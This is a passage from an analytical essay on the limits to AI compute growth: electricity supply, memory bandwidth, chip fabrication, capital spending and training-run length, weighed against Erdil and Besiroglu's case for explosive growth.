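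Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used a similar comparison to argue that physical limits are so distant that they are very unlikely to stop AI from causing explosive growth this century, which they defined as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. They thought that fundamental limits would permit 10⁴⁰ operations a year on Earth, enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers at about 10²³ operations per worker per year.

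The figure of 10⁴⁰ operations a year depends on very advanced hardware. At 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, that many operations would take about three times the world's electricity. With conventional chips at their limit, they would take more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a number that large, since a trillion virtual workers would already transform the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is about output, which can grow by adding workers, so it is stronger against a limit on the number of minds than against a limit on how intelligent one mind can become.

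### What would run short first

Sceptics have a better case with limits on electricity, memory, factories and money, because these already restrict AI companies.

The bank MUFG's note *Inflection Point for AI Expansion Has Shifted to Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) argues that energy is now a tighter constraint than silicon. It estimates that the power and cooling Rubin requires take 24 months to build. A rough calculation supports the concern. If the 20 million AI chips that designers had shipped by the end of 2025 draw 700 watts each, they use 14 gigawatts, or 0.4 percent of the world's electricity. If computing power grows 2.5-fold and efficiency improves by 35 percent each year, power use grows by about 85 percent a year and would reach 30 percent of today's electricity supply around the end of 2032. World electricity generation usually grows by only a few percent a year, so either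 power stations are built much faster or the growth of AI computing slows within several years.

The price of electricity is a much weaker constraint than its supply. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an H100 costing 30,000 dollars would use only about 3,000 dollars' worth of electricity in five years. AI companies can therefore outbid most other users for power, but existing generating capacity limits how much they can buy.

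Memory could limit useful computing before arithmetic does. Rubin can read up to 22 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, and it can perform about 800 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A language model needs only about two operations per parameter for each token, so the chip has to serve around 400 conversations at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Memory also uses much more energy than arithmetic. Figures that Ho and colleagues collected imply that fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as one 16-bit operation. Their limit for conventional chips counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic units, so it is optimistic for work that depends on memory.

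Stacked memory has eased the problem, but *Semiconductors will see an end of history* argues that each extra layer costs more and sits further from the processor, so stacking will stop being worthwhile at some height. It favors putting arithmetic inside the memory, a design that the conventional limit excludes.

Spending can't keep doubling every year for long either. Six of the largest data-centre companies are spending 700 billion dollars in 2026, and five more doublings would bring that to 22 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of current world output. The cost of a single training run is a smaller obstacle. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's.

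The leading developers can also grow for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It could expand at most seven- to tenfold this way, and after that only as fast as factories make chips. Developers can also increase training compute by running each training run for longer, but only up to a point, because a run that takes too long is out of date before it ends. Epoch AI expects this limit could slow growth in training compute after 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth would fall from its recent fivefold to about threefold.

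Chip research also takes time. Today's manufacturing process is the product of more than 60 years of trial and error, according to *Semiconductors will see an end of history*. Even automated researchers would have to wait for machines to make and test the chips. The essay tentatively predicts that progress in chips will end in perhaps 30 years.

### Slower growth or no growth

Most of these nearer limits restrict how fast computing can grow, not how much there can be. For example, AI's electricity use would have to grow about 40-fold to reach 30 percent of today's supply. That would take six years at 85 percent growth a year, or 20 years at 20 percent. The slower path would end with at least as much computing, because chips would have had longer to improve.

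Limited computing capacity recently slowed the growth of training compute in GPT models. Each earlier model had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, and continuing that trend would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that such a run would have needed at least 200,000 processors for months, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for everything it did. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute than for GPT-4.5 and got more out of other methods. Nobody could have built capacity fast enough to sustain the trend, because a hundredfold increase every two years requires a tenfold increase each year. The article calls the result "a pause, not a halt". Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has since continued to double every seven months.

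A slowdown can still matter a great deal, because an explosion that takes 20 years instead of two gives people time to react, and by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition it may not count as an explosion. They calculated that physical capital such as factories would have to grow by about 30 percent a year to keep up with explosive growth. The closest precedent they found is China, whose economy grew by about 10 percent a year for long periods and 15 percent in its best years. They thought shortages of land, energy or capital were unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they were less confident of this than about fundamental physics.

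A limit on how many chips factories can make each year can also limit how many are in use, because chips wear out or become obsolete. If factories make 10 million chips a year and each lasts five years, the number in use levels off at 50 million. But once new chips are no better than old ones, owners have no reason to replace a chip that still works. If chips then last 20 years, the same factories can keep 200 million in use.
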